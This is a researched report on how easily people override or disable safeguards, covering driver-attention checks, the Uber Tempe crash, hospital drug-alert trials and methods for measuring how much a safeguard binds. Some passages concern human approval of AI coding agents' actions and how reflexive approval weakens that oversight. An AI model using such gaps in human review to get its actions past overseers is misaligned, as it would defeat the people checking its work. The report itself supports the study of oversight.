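# How Easily Operators Override or Disable AI Safeguards, and What That Reveals

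## What counts as a safeguard, and the ways it can be overridden

A safeguard is a feature or rule meant to stop or correct a dangerous action by an automated system or the person using it. Cars have safeguards, such as a chime that sounds when the driver looks away. So do the software doctors use to write prescriptions and the AI agents that write code or send email for a user. Many of these safeguards leave people a way around them, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. A safeguard protects people only if it changes what the person or organisation running the system does.

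In a 2020 Tesla Model 3, Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road. The software of the time checked the driver's attention only through a torque sensor in the steering wheel. When the sensor detected no hands for a short while, the car displayed a gray icon and a flashing blue light, with a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing, the car gave a series of stronger alarms, then slowed to a stop and made Autopilot unavailable for the rest of the trip. A driver reading a phone could clear the first warning by nudging the wheel without looking up. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reported that some drivers new to Autopilot learned within a month to time such moves and stay distracted in between.

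The reminder got the driver to put a hand on the wheel. IIHS, which rates these systems, wants drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it, so the reminder achieved at most half of that aim. A safeguard *binds* to the extent that it changes behaviour in dangerous situations. We can't tell whether the reminder bound this driver from a log of reminders and steering inputs, because the log includes the prompt and the quick response but not where the driver was looking. We would have to compare what the driver did with what they would have done without the reminder.

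The *operator* is whoever runs the system: a driver, a test driver, a clinician, a software developer, or the company that deploys the product. One system can have several operators, and their goals may differ. *Overriding* a safeguard or an automated system means going against it in one instance while leaving it in place. *Disabling* a safeguard means switching it off for a period, for a session, or permanently.

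European car law distinguishes overriding a safeguard from disabling it. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which sets safety requirements for new vehicles, requires that drivers be able to override emergency braking and emergency lane keeping. Disabling these systems takes more work, because the driver has to switch them off one at a time through a sequence of actions, and both come back on at the next start. Drivers can easily mute the audible warnings, but doing so must leave every other function running.

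Medical usage is less settled. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2025), a US government body, describes clinicians declining a recommendation from decision-support software, often with a prompt for the reason. This can be hard to identify. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of medication alerts, counts an override when the order stays unchanged after the alert or when an identical prescription for the same patient follows within 48 hours. The researchers added the second criterion after noticing that many physicians who seemed to accept an alert placed the order again later.

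### How a safeguard fails to constrain

The simplest kind of override is dismissal, as when a doctor closes a warning and the order stands. The doctor may have weighed the warning carefully or clicked from habit, but either way the software can record the warning and the response. The *override rate* is the share of a safeguard's signals that operators override, calculated from these records.

Nudging the steering wheel is a different kind of failure, and it is harder to spot because the driver defeats the purpose of the check while technically passing it, so the system logs compliance. The same can happen when an operator must type a reason but the program accepts any text.

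An operator can also switch the safeguard off. A disabled safeguard sends no signals to dismiss, so the override rate may even look better. We therefore need a second figure, *coverage*, which is the share of operation during which the safeguard is switched on and applies.

Sometimes a company disables a safeguard before the operator takes the controls. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash, found that the car had left the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving, so the test driver had not overridden the factory brakes that night. The two companies had set it up this way because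 the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking active, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though these results are optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

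Finally, the dangerous activity may fall outside the safeguard's scope. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital where software checks every outpatient prescription against a set of rules. In the first three months of 2024, the software flagged between two and four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of mometasone, a nasal spray. In mid-April pharmacists revised the dosage rules for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Presumably doctors had been writing much the same prescriptions all along, and the old rules had not covered those doses. The safeguard had a large effect once the rules did cover them, and over the year 85% of the flagged mometasone prescriptions never went out.

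### The effort an override takes

Safeguards also differ in what an operator must do to proceed despite them. An operator can pass a *soft stop* on the spot, but not a *hard stop*. The scale below includes the steps between these two.

| Type of safeguard | What the operator must do to go ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Nothing | A dashboard display of the speed limit |
| Soft stop | Acknowledge or close the signal | A drug warning that disappears at a click |
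| Soft stop with a required reason | Explain the decision | A prescribing warning that doctors must answer in writing |
| Approval by a second person | Get someone else to agree | A biometric identification that two people must confirm |
| Hard stop | Change the action itself | Software that will not issue a prescription until the doctor revises it |

The Shanghai hospital used three of these settings side by side. At the lowest, the doctor saw a reminder and could carry on, and 0.99% of flagged prescriptions were not issued. At the middle setting, the doctor had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and the share rose to 54.2%. At the mandatory setting, the doctor had to revise the prescription, and the share reached 96.91%. Some of the gap could come from the kinds of problem each setting handled, because the hospital did not assign the settings at random. Across all settings, 67.77%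 of prescriptions flagged for a questionable dose or frequency were not issued, compared with 1.7% of those flagged over the reason for giving the drug.

The hospital also had a form of second-person approval. When a pharmacist was online, a doctor's written reason went to the pharmacist for review. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription was set to go through, and that time limit ran out in 295 of the 1,384 cases sent for review. If the pharmacist refused, the doctor could reject the refusal by writing another reason. Tang and colleagues report that doctors rejected 60 of 220 refusals, and 58 of those 60 prescriptions went out. For a determined doctor, this form of approval was therefore a soft stop that required two written reasons instead of one.

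The EU's AI Act contains a stricter version. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, an organisation may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Silence does not count as consent. Governments can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

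Labels are generally a poor guide to how a safeguard works. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a study of how clinics applied a state law, defines a hard stop as any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, a hard stop blocks the order, but a call to a pharmacist or specialist may lift it. By the definitions above, the first could be a soft stop and the second could be second-person approval. The North Carolina study also lists pre-filled defaults, which fit the scale awkwardly. The form opens with three, five or seven days' worth of opioids already entered, and a doctor who wants more has to type a different number.

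### Two directions of override

In the hospital, the safeguard is a software warning, and a human overrides it. In other settings, the human is the safeguard and overrides the machine to correct it, as when a test driver grabs the wheel from an automated system or a user refuses a *permission prompt*, an AI agent's request for approval before it acts.

Cars have overrides in both directions, and which one matters depends on how much of the driving the car does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard, defines six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking, which SAE doesn't count as driving automation. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, often called driver assistance, it handles both, and the driver must supervise at all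 times. From Level 3 up, an *automated driving system* does the whole driving task. A Level 3 system drives only within set conditions and needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over but still drives only within set conditions. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could.

The human's power to override changes with the level of automation. A Level 3 system must disengage immediately when the user asks, whereas a Level 4 or 5 system may delay. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 also do not let the user engage them outside their set conditions. Uber's test system enforced only some of its limits this way. The software would not engage off the mapped route, but avoiding heavy rain and snow was a rule the test driver had to follow.

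At Level 2 the main safeguard is the human driver, who keeps that role in SAE International's scheme even after they stop watching the road. Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance, no responsibility passes to the system. That remains true under newer rules that ask less of the driver's hands. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, reports that a UN working party endorsed hands-off driving on motorways and overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation in January 2026. The attention reminder in the Tesla exists to keep the driver fit to correct the car, so the nudge weakens both the reminder and the driver's supervision. Other makes have similar problems. IIHS found in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that many vehicles do not adequately monitor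 whether the driver is looking at the road or ready to take control.

When people often override a machine's warnings, the count alone doesn't show whether they are ignoring good advice or the advice is bad. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The share of overrides that expert raters judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

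When a human driver is the safeguard, the event to count is the *takeover*, in which a person resumes driving from the automated system, with or without a request. In tests, engineers also count the *disengagement*, the end of automated driving, whether the driver or the system starts it. Takeover counts are ambiguous, since a high count can mean a weak system or an alert driver, and a low one can mean a good system or a driver who has stopped looking. In Tempe, the test driver took over once, when the system announced that it was disengaging, and then not again for 19 minutes, until 0.02 seconds before impact. A count of takeovers would have made those 19 minutes look excellent, although, according to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show and spent 34% of her time in motion on public roads looking down at the centre console.

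### Why designers leave a way through

An easy override is not always a defect, because safeguards raise false alarms and some do harm when they act on them. The European Union gives these reasons for letting drivers refuse in the preamble to its vehicle law. Bad weather, leftover road markings in construction zones and missing signs can all mislead speed assistance, so the driver may switch it off. Emergency braking or lane keeping could, in some situations, create a greater danger than the one it detected, so the driver must be able to override it. The same law forbids any off switch for the event data recorder, which stores information from just before, during and after a crash. That rule is easier to insist on because the recorder does not brake or steer the car.

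Hospitals face the same problem with higher stakes on both sides. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes an alert, close to a hard stop, that caused clinically important delays in treatment, and notes that many prescribing alerts are not clinically relevant. Making such alerts harder to override would do patients some harm, and the harm would grow with the number of false alerts.

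Overrides also exist because people need to be able to stop a faulty machine. Uber's test driver could end automated driving at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing down a red knob, and that should be easy to do. Article 14 of the AI Act likewise requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state.

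Leaving the decision to a human only helps if the human is paying attention. Uber's engineers worried that their system would brake hard for hazards that did not exist, so they designed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took control. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. In the Tempe crash, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, while the driver was still looking down.

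Machine-tool designers have long dealt with workers who tamper with guards. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which covers the interlocks that stop a machine when someone opens its guard, includes measures that make interlocks harder to defeat and a clause on minimising the motivation to defeat them. For example, a worker who can clear a jam without opening the guard has less reason to tamper with it.

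## How to measure how much a safeguard binds

Economists call a constraint binding when removing it would change the outcome. A budget of €3,000 a month binds a household that would otherwise spend €4,000, but not one that would spend €2,500 anyway, even though the second household always stays within the budget.

A safeguard can bind in some dangerous situations and not in others, so we measure its effect as the probability of safe action with the safeguard minus the probability without it. The override rate is much easier to get, but it doesn't measure this difference.

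### Why the override rate cannot do the job

Suppose a safeguard gives 1,000 signals in a year, of which 30 concern real hazards. A perfect operator heeds those 30 and overrides the other 970, for an override rate of 97%. An operator who overrides 97% of signals at random also heeds 30, but on average she catches only about 3% of the real hazards. An operator with the worst possible judgement could heed 30 false alarms and override every real hazard, and the rate would still be 97%.

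Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Imagine 10,000 situations, 33 of them dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and raises an alarm in 10% of the safe ones will give about 30 true alarms and 997 false ones. In their 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect it. They write that this often happens because designers set the detector's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is.

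Users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users may well be clicking by reflex, as Anthropic infers, but careful users would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were harmless.

An override rate higher than the share of false alarms proves that the operator overrode some real warnings. If 30 of the 1,000 signals are real and she overrides 99% of the total, she has heeded only ten signals and must have let at least 20 hazards through. A lower rate doesn't show whether she heeded the real warnings, and we can't apply the test until someone has worked out how many of the signals were false.

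*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalises the problem. It considers a person who has made a judgement, sees an AI's recommendation and must choose between the two. It compares this person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always in the cases where following it helps most. The paper calls the gap between them *discrimination loss*, and separately counts the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. Our perfect and random operators heed the same number of signals, so the whole difference between them is discrimination loss.

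### A formula for the gain in safe action

It is better to start from the hazard than from the signal. Five probabilities describe what can happen when a dangerous situation arises:

- *a* is coverage, the chance that the safeguard is on and applies.
- *d* is the chance that it signals, given a hazard.
- *c* is the chance that the operator acts safely, given a hazard and a signal.
- *b* is the chance that the operator acts safely with no safeguard.
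- *b′* is the chance that the operator acts safely when the safeguard is on but silent.

If the safeguard is off, the operator acts safely with probability *b*. If it is on and signals, the probability is *c*, and if it is on and silent, *b′*. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the chance of safe action with the safeguard installed:

(1 − a)b + a[dc + (1 − d)b′]

Without the safeguard the chance is simply *b*. Subtracting *b* and rearranging leaves the gain:

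**a[d(c − b) + (1 − d)(b′ − b)]**

The difference *c − b* is how much the signal changes behaviour. It is zero for a driver who would have braked anyway, however promptly she brakes after the chime. The difference *b′ − b* is how much having the safeguard changes behaviour towards hazards it misses. It is zero if operators watch as closely during silence as they would without the safeguard, and negative if they have come to depend on it. A driver who trusts the blind-spot light may stop turning her head, and when the light misses a motorcycle she is worse off than a driver without the light. Both differences are multiplied by coverage, because the safeguard has neither effect when it is off.

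| Invented case | a | d | b | b′ | c | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators usually heed real warnings | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Operators usually ignore real warnings | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.072 |
| Operators usually heed them, but coverage is half as high | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.252 |
| Operators are careful with or without the safeguard | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
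| The detector is weak and operators trust its silence | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | −0.020 |

With *b* at 0.2, operators who have no safeguard act safely in 20 of 100 dangerous situations. The safeguard raises this to about 70 if they usually heed real warnings, but only to about 27 if they usually ignore them. In three of the five cases, operators respond safely to 90% of real warnings, yet the gains are 0.504, 0.252 and zero. Someone who knew only how operators respond to signals could not distinguish these three cases. With the weak detector, the safeguard makes operators slightly less safe.

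Coverage has to be measured as a share of dangerous situations, and a share of hours or miles is only a stand-in for that. If drivers switch lane keeping off on winding roads, it might be on for 80% of their miles but a much smaller share of their hazards. Safeguards may also catch mainly the obvious hazards, which operators would have noticed anyway. The total gain is still correct if *b* is the average over all the hazards covered, but the signals then account for only part of *c − b*.

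Changing one term can also change the others. Suppose the detector becomes more sensitive, so that *d* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the extra false alarms wear operators down until *c* falls from 0.9 to 0.8. With *b* at 0.2, *d(c − b)* drops from 0.63 to 0.594. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents that refer risky actions to a human. Each referral draws on a limited supply of attention, so the safest policy refers fewer actions than it could.

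### Acting on signals and trusting silence

The formula treats *c* and *b′* separately because people respond differently to alarms and to silence. Joachim Meyer named these responses *compliance* and *reliance* in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting on a signal, and reliance means taking silence as a sign that all is well. For example, a pilot with a warning light for carburettor ice complies if she acts when the light comes on, and relies on it if she stops checking for ice herself while the light is off.

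In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer describe compliance and reliance as somewhat independent, with different causes. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, while missed hazards make people monitor more and so rely less.

The evidence on false alarms is more mixed than that suggests. In experiments on road scenes, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. It cites simulator studies in which compliance hardly varied with the false alarm rate, and one in which false alarms helped, because people who ignored the system suffered less when it missed something. In the formula's terms, *c* fell in that study but *b′* held up.

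Doctors' responses to software reminders have been easier to measure. *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009) proposed statistics for four responses and tried them on data from a large reminder system for cardiovascular disease. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* (Boos, Herzog and colleagues, 2022) defines the terms. *Compliance* means that people take a necessary action more often with the system than without it, which makes *c − b* positive. *Reactance* means that the system makes the necessary action less likely. *Spillover* means taking a necessary action when no reminder appeared, perhaps because earlier reminders taught the doctor the guideline, and it can raise *b′* above *b*. The cardiovascular data contained evidence of compliance but not of reliance, so these doctors did not seem to take the absence of a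 reminder as a sign that no action was needed.

Some reliance on alerts is sensible, however. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, model an operator who intervenes whenever the evidence of a hazard passes a threshold. In their example, the operator and the alert system are equally good at telling hazards from noise, and missing a hazard is twice as bad as intervening unnecessarily. The best policy is to lower the threshold after an alert and raise it when there is none. Their thresholds imply that an ideal operator catches about 88% of hazards without the system. With it, the operator catches 97% of the hazards that trigger an alert and 57% of those that don't. The alert sounds for 79% of hazards, so the operator still catches about 88% overall, and the gain by the formula is almost zero.

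Yet the alert has helped this operator, because needless interventions fall from about 58% of safe situations to 45%. The formula omits both this benefit and the harm a safeguard does when it blocks a treatment the patient needs. Anyone who uses it should also report how often the safeguard makes operators stop needlessly. Otherwise a safeguard that blocked every action would get the best possible score.

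Real operators also rarely behave like the ideal one. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that people who trust a poor alert too much can do worse than they would without it. People can also trust a good alert too little. Douer and Meyer had 60 students sort items into intact and defective by judging a rectangle's length, with a red or green light as advice. When the students couldn't judge length reliably and the light was accurate, they should have shifted their threshold by 3.9 units between red and green, but on average they shifted it by 2.0.

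Parasuraman and Riley's vocabulary covers both errors. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can leave nobody watching when it fails. *Disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little. They also define *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people left running it. Misuse of a safeguard typically lowers *b′*, while disuse lowers *c*, or lowers *a* if the operator switches the safeguard off. These labels include a judgement, though, and the operator's behaviour alone isn't enough to make it.

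### Ways to estimate the terms

Researchers can measure some of these probabilities directly. The hardest to measure is *b*, because once a safeguard is in place, nobody sees what operators would have done without it.

| Method | What it can estimate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Coverage by time or distance, and the override rate | Hazards that raise no signal are missing |
| Seeded hazards | *c*, and *b′* if some hazards come without a signal | People behave differently in a test |
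| Randomised changes in override effort | The effect of the change, or the whole gain if one group has no safeguard | The groups influence each other |
| Expert review of overrides | The share of overrides that were mistakes | Hindsight |
| Simulation | What would have happened in a particular event | The modeller's assumptions |

**Logs** are cheap to collect and cover everyone, but it is easy to mistake agreement with a safeguard for obedience to it. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measured compliance as the share of bags flagged by a diagnostic aid that the screener also rejected. This measure treats a screener who would have spotted a knife unaided the same as one who simply followed the aid. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* handled this better by also having participants do the task without the system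 and measuring how far each person's threshold moved when they had it. This gives each person a baseline, although the effect of practice between the two rounds can be mistaken for an effect of the system.

Douer and Meyer use a statistic that needs no baseline. It is the share of the uncertainty about an operator's choices that remains once we know the system's output. A share of 1 means the choices are independent of the output, and a share of 0 means the output determines them. An attentive operator and an accurate detector respond to the same hazards, so they will often agree even if the operator never looks at the detector. The statistic will then overstate how much the system binds the operator.

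Activity logs are no more reliable as evidence of attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. When a defect in the agent's code made an automated check fail, participants readily identified the faulty code. When defective code passed the checks, they often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic tests that would have looked like diligence in a log but could not have exposed the defect.

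The same experiment used **seeded hazards**, which researchers plant so that they know the right answer in advance. If we treat the automated checks as the safeguard, the visible failures are evidence about *c* and the silent defects are evidence about *b′*. Estimating *b* would require another group working with no checks. Many seeded tests measure only *c*. For example, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a prompt for a dangerous command, and 143 refused it.

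People in a test may be more alert than usual because someone is watching, or less careful because nothing of their own is at stake, so the results could err in either direction. Seeding also tends to make hazards far more common than they are in ordinary work, which teaches participants to expect them. A good design also includes many harmless cases, because a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with only unsafe requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had 80 volunteers judge both unsafe and legitimate requests from an AI agent, across four versions of the approval screen.

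**Randomised changes in override effort** come closest to answering the original question. Researchers give some operators a safeguard that is harder to pass and compare what the groups do, as in the hospital trial of a near-hard stop that delayed some patients' treatment. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, unlike the prescriptions under each setting at the Shanghai hospital. In the laboratory, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave everyone the same 18 actions by an AI assistant to keep the hazards constant. The conditions differed only in which actions prompted the user, ran automatically or were blocked automatically.

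Comparing a soft stop with a hard stop measures the effect of the extra effort, but measuring how much the soft stop itself achieves requires a control group without one. *Reminders to physicians from an introspective computer medical record* (1984) describes a two-year trial in a general medicine clinic, in which researchers randomly assigned practitioners to receive computer reminders or to a control group. The control group's behaviour provides an estimate of *b* under ordinary working conditions. But colleagues in one clinic talk to each other, and if the control group picks up habits from doctors who see the reminders, the trial will understate the effect.

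**Expert review** of overrides can separate sensible overrides from mistakes and still be badly misleading when most signals are false alarms. The operator who overrides at random passes over 970 signals, of which about 941 are false alarms. Experts would correctly judge 97% of her overrides appropriate, although she let 29 of the 30 hazards through. Reviewers therefore need to count the real hazards among all the signals, including those the operator heeded, and calculate the share of those hazards she acted on. What reviewers know also affects their verdicts. One who knows the patient was harmed will probably judge the override more severely than one who does not. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining case reviews with rejection rates and the time reviewers spend, because a high correction rate alone does not establish good oversight.

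**Simulation** is useful when the event is too rare or too dangerous to stage. Companies testing automated cars use it to estimate whether a car would have crashed had the test driver not taken over. After the Tempe crash, Volvo used it to estimate what its disabled brakes would have done. It can estimate the effect of an override in a single case, which none of the other methods does well. The result depends on the modeller's assumptions about sensors, brakes and the other people on the road. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which in effect set *d* close to 1, even though *d* is one of the things a test of a safeguard should measure.

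## Drug warnings in hospitals: what happens when override is made harder

When a hospital doctor orders a drug on a computer, the prescribing software checks the order against a database of known problems, using the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies, age and kidney function. If it finds a match, it shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning. Overriding usually takes a click, and sometimes the doctor has to pick a reason from a list. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a system at a Japanese university hospital that required a password to override warnings.

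Most of these systems are rule-based, meaning they apply rules written by people and don't learn from data. They are far simpler than the AI systems discussed elsewhere in this report, but they are relevant because researchers have run experiments that randomly assigned some doctors a version that was harder to override.

Fixed rules take little account of the individual patient, so they produce many false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 warnings about drug interactions that the system graded very severe, issued at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Almost half were about the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software searched for interacting drugs over too long a period and did not use measurements, such as heart tracings, that would have shown whether the patient was at risk. Doctors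 overrode 88.2% of the warnings. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in 3.2% of cases.

### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

Override rates have been high since researchers began measuring them. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety warnings. For interaction warnings alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the pooled rate at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

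These averages are a poor guide to any one hospital, because practically all the variation between studies in the 2024 analysis reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Override rates also depend on which warnings are counted. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, report that doctors at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives a rate of 46.2% for the same study, apparently because it counts six types of warning instead of three.

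Nanji and colleagues also had experts judge the overrides, and the experts considered about 60% appropriate. The same group had earlier assessed 600 outpatient overrides by reviewing patients' charts. The table shows four types of warning that outpatient doctors overrode at similar rates.

| Type of warning | Overridden, outpatients | Overrides that experts judged appropriate, outpatients | Overrides that experts judged appropriate, inpatients |
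|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 77.4% | 92% | 96.5% |
| Hospital's drug list has a preferred substitute | 85.0% | 57% | 82.5% |
| Drug or dose is unsuitable at the patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 26.4% |
| Drug or dose is unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 2.2% |

Outpatient doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings almost equally often, but their overrides were nearly always right for allergies and nearly always wrong for kidneys. A hospital that ranked its warnings by override rate would have no reason to treat these two differently, although the allergy warnings need fewer false alarms and the kidney warnings need more attention from doctors. The shares are rough because the 600 outpatient overrides were split among eight types of warning, but the gap is too wide to be explained by small samples.

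Allergy warnings are often false because the record is out of date or vague, or because the patient has since taken the drug without trouble. Doctors can usually find this out by asking the patient. A kidney warning depends on a laboratory value, and the harm from an excessive dose may build up slowly, which perhaps makes the warning easier to dismiss.

Whether an override is appropriate is a matter of judgement. In the studies that the 2020 review covers, teams of doctors, pharmacists and nurses wrote criteria for each type of warning and checked the doctor's stated reason against the chart and the guidelines. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons, and reviewers could accept it if monitoring was a sensible response. Raters within a study agreed very well, but findings varied widely between studies. In two intensive care studies listed in the review, doctors overrode about 87%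 and 92% of interaction warnings. Reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first and 82% in the second. Differences in the warnings or the doctors may explain some of this gap, but its size suggests that the criteria differed too.

Clinicians who override many drug warnings can still have good reasons for most of their overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction warnings in primary care practices that had already screened out many of the unimportant ones. Experts reviewed a sample of eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% appropriate. But of the other 158 overrides, 34 put patients at higher risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 put them at higher risk of heart damage.

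### Two trials of harder overrides

In August 2006, a team led by Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, started two randomised trials a week apart. Both tested ways to stop clinicians from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a drug that makes bleeding more likely.

One trial tested a warning against combining the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with a second drug. Software warns about many drug interactions, and Strom considered this one of the very few shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The trial randomised 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, at two Philadelphia hospitals. Half got what the team called a nearly hard stop. If they ordered both drugs together, or one for a patient already on the other, they saw a message that the order could not go through. They could get past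 it by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or by telephoning the pharmacist, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a trade-press account. The other half worked under the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist called the prescriber about the combination.

The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 warnings (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) with usual practice. After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering with the stop were about an eighth of the odds without it (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.045 to 0.33). Clinicians still reordered the drug after 83 of the warnings with the stop, and in 78 of those cases the drug was warfarin.

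The difference of 44 percentage points is the stop's gain over a pharmacist's phone call, so it doesn't measure how the stop compares with no safeguard. The ten-minute window was also short, so a clinician who reordered after 15 minutes counted as having responded well. The study of medication alerts described earlier tracked repeat prescriptions for 48 hours.

The university's ethics board ended the planned seven-month trial a month early, in February 2007, because the stop had delayed needed treatment for four patients. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought that clinicians had probably been distracted partway through the order and never called the pharmacist. Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients was harmed. But David Bates, a Boston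 physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, was particularly worried about the antibiotic because it is the best drug for some serious infections. He argued that for patients with those infections, waiting was riskier than taking the two drugs together.

The same board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the stop was so obviously beneficial that leaving patients in the control group would be unethical.

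If clinicians facing the stop had responded as the control group did, about 26 of their 194 warnings would have led to the desired response. The stop therefore prevented roughly 85 more reorders, or 21 for each delay that the monitoring found. Whether that was a good trade depends on how many bleeds the stop prevented, which the trial was not designed to measure. Preventing some of those 85 reorders would not have improved care anyway. After the trial, about 300 patients a year at these hospitals were still receiving both drugs, some with good reason, such as patients with HIV.

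*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports the other trial, which dealt with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, a family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. It ran until December 2007 with 1,963 clinicians. The control group saw the standard commercial warning, a message box that required no answer, while the other group had to respond to a customised warning. According to Syfrah (2009), which reproduces the trial's registration, the customised warning prompted the prescriber for a "reason for override".

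The extra step had no detectable effect. Clinicians refrained from reordering after 114 of 464 customised warnings (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). The adjusted odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the customised warning (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). That range includes both a cut of almost a third in the odds and a doubling, but it excludes an improvement close to the one in the antibiotic trial.

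Effort may not explain the whole contrast, since the trials also differed in the drugs involved and in what the control groups received. Still, the two extra demands were very different. Giving a reason takes a few seconds, and then the order goes through. Getting past the nearly hard stop required a phone call unless the patient fit the pneumonia exemption, and this effort both made the stop work and caused the delays. If the clinician did nothing, the patient went without the drug.

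At the Shanghai hospital, far fewer flagged prescriptions went out when doctors had to revise them or give a reason, which seems to conflict with the painkiller trial. This may be partly because the hospital did not assign its settings at random. Its doctors could also expect a pharmacist to read their reasons, and giving a reason that nobody reads is little different from clicking past a warning.

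Giving doctors better information doesn't reliably reduce overrides either. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), a doctoral thesis from Rotterdam, reports an experiment that added the seriousness of the interaction to each warning. Doctors were better informed, and they overrode the warnings more often. This may have been an improvement if they used the seriousness rating to skip warnings about minor interactions.

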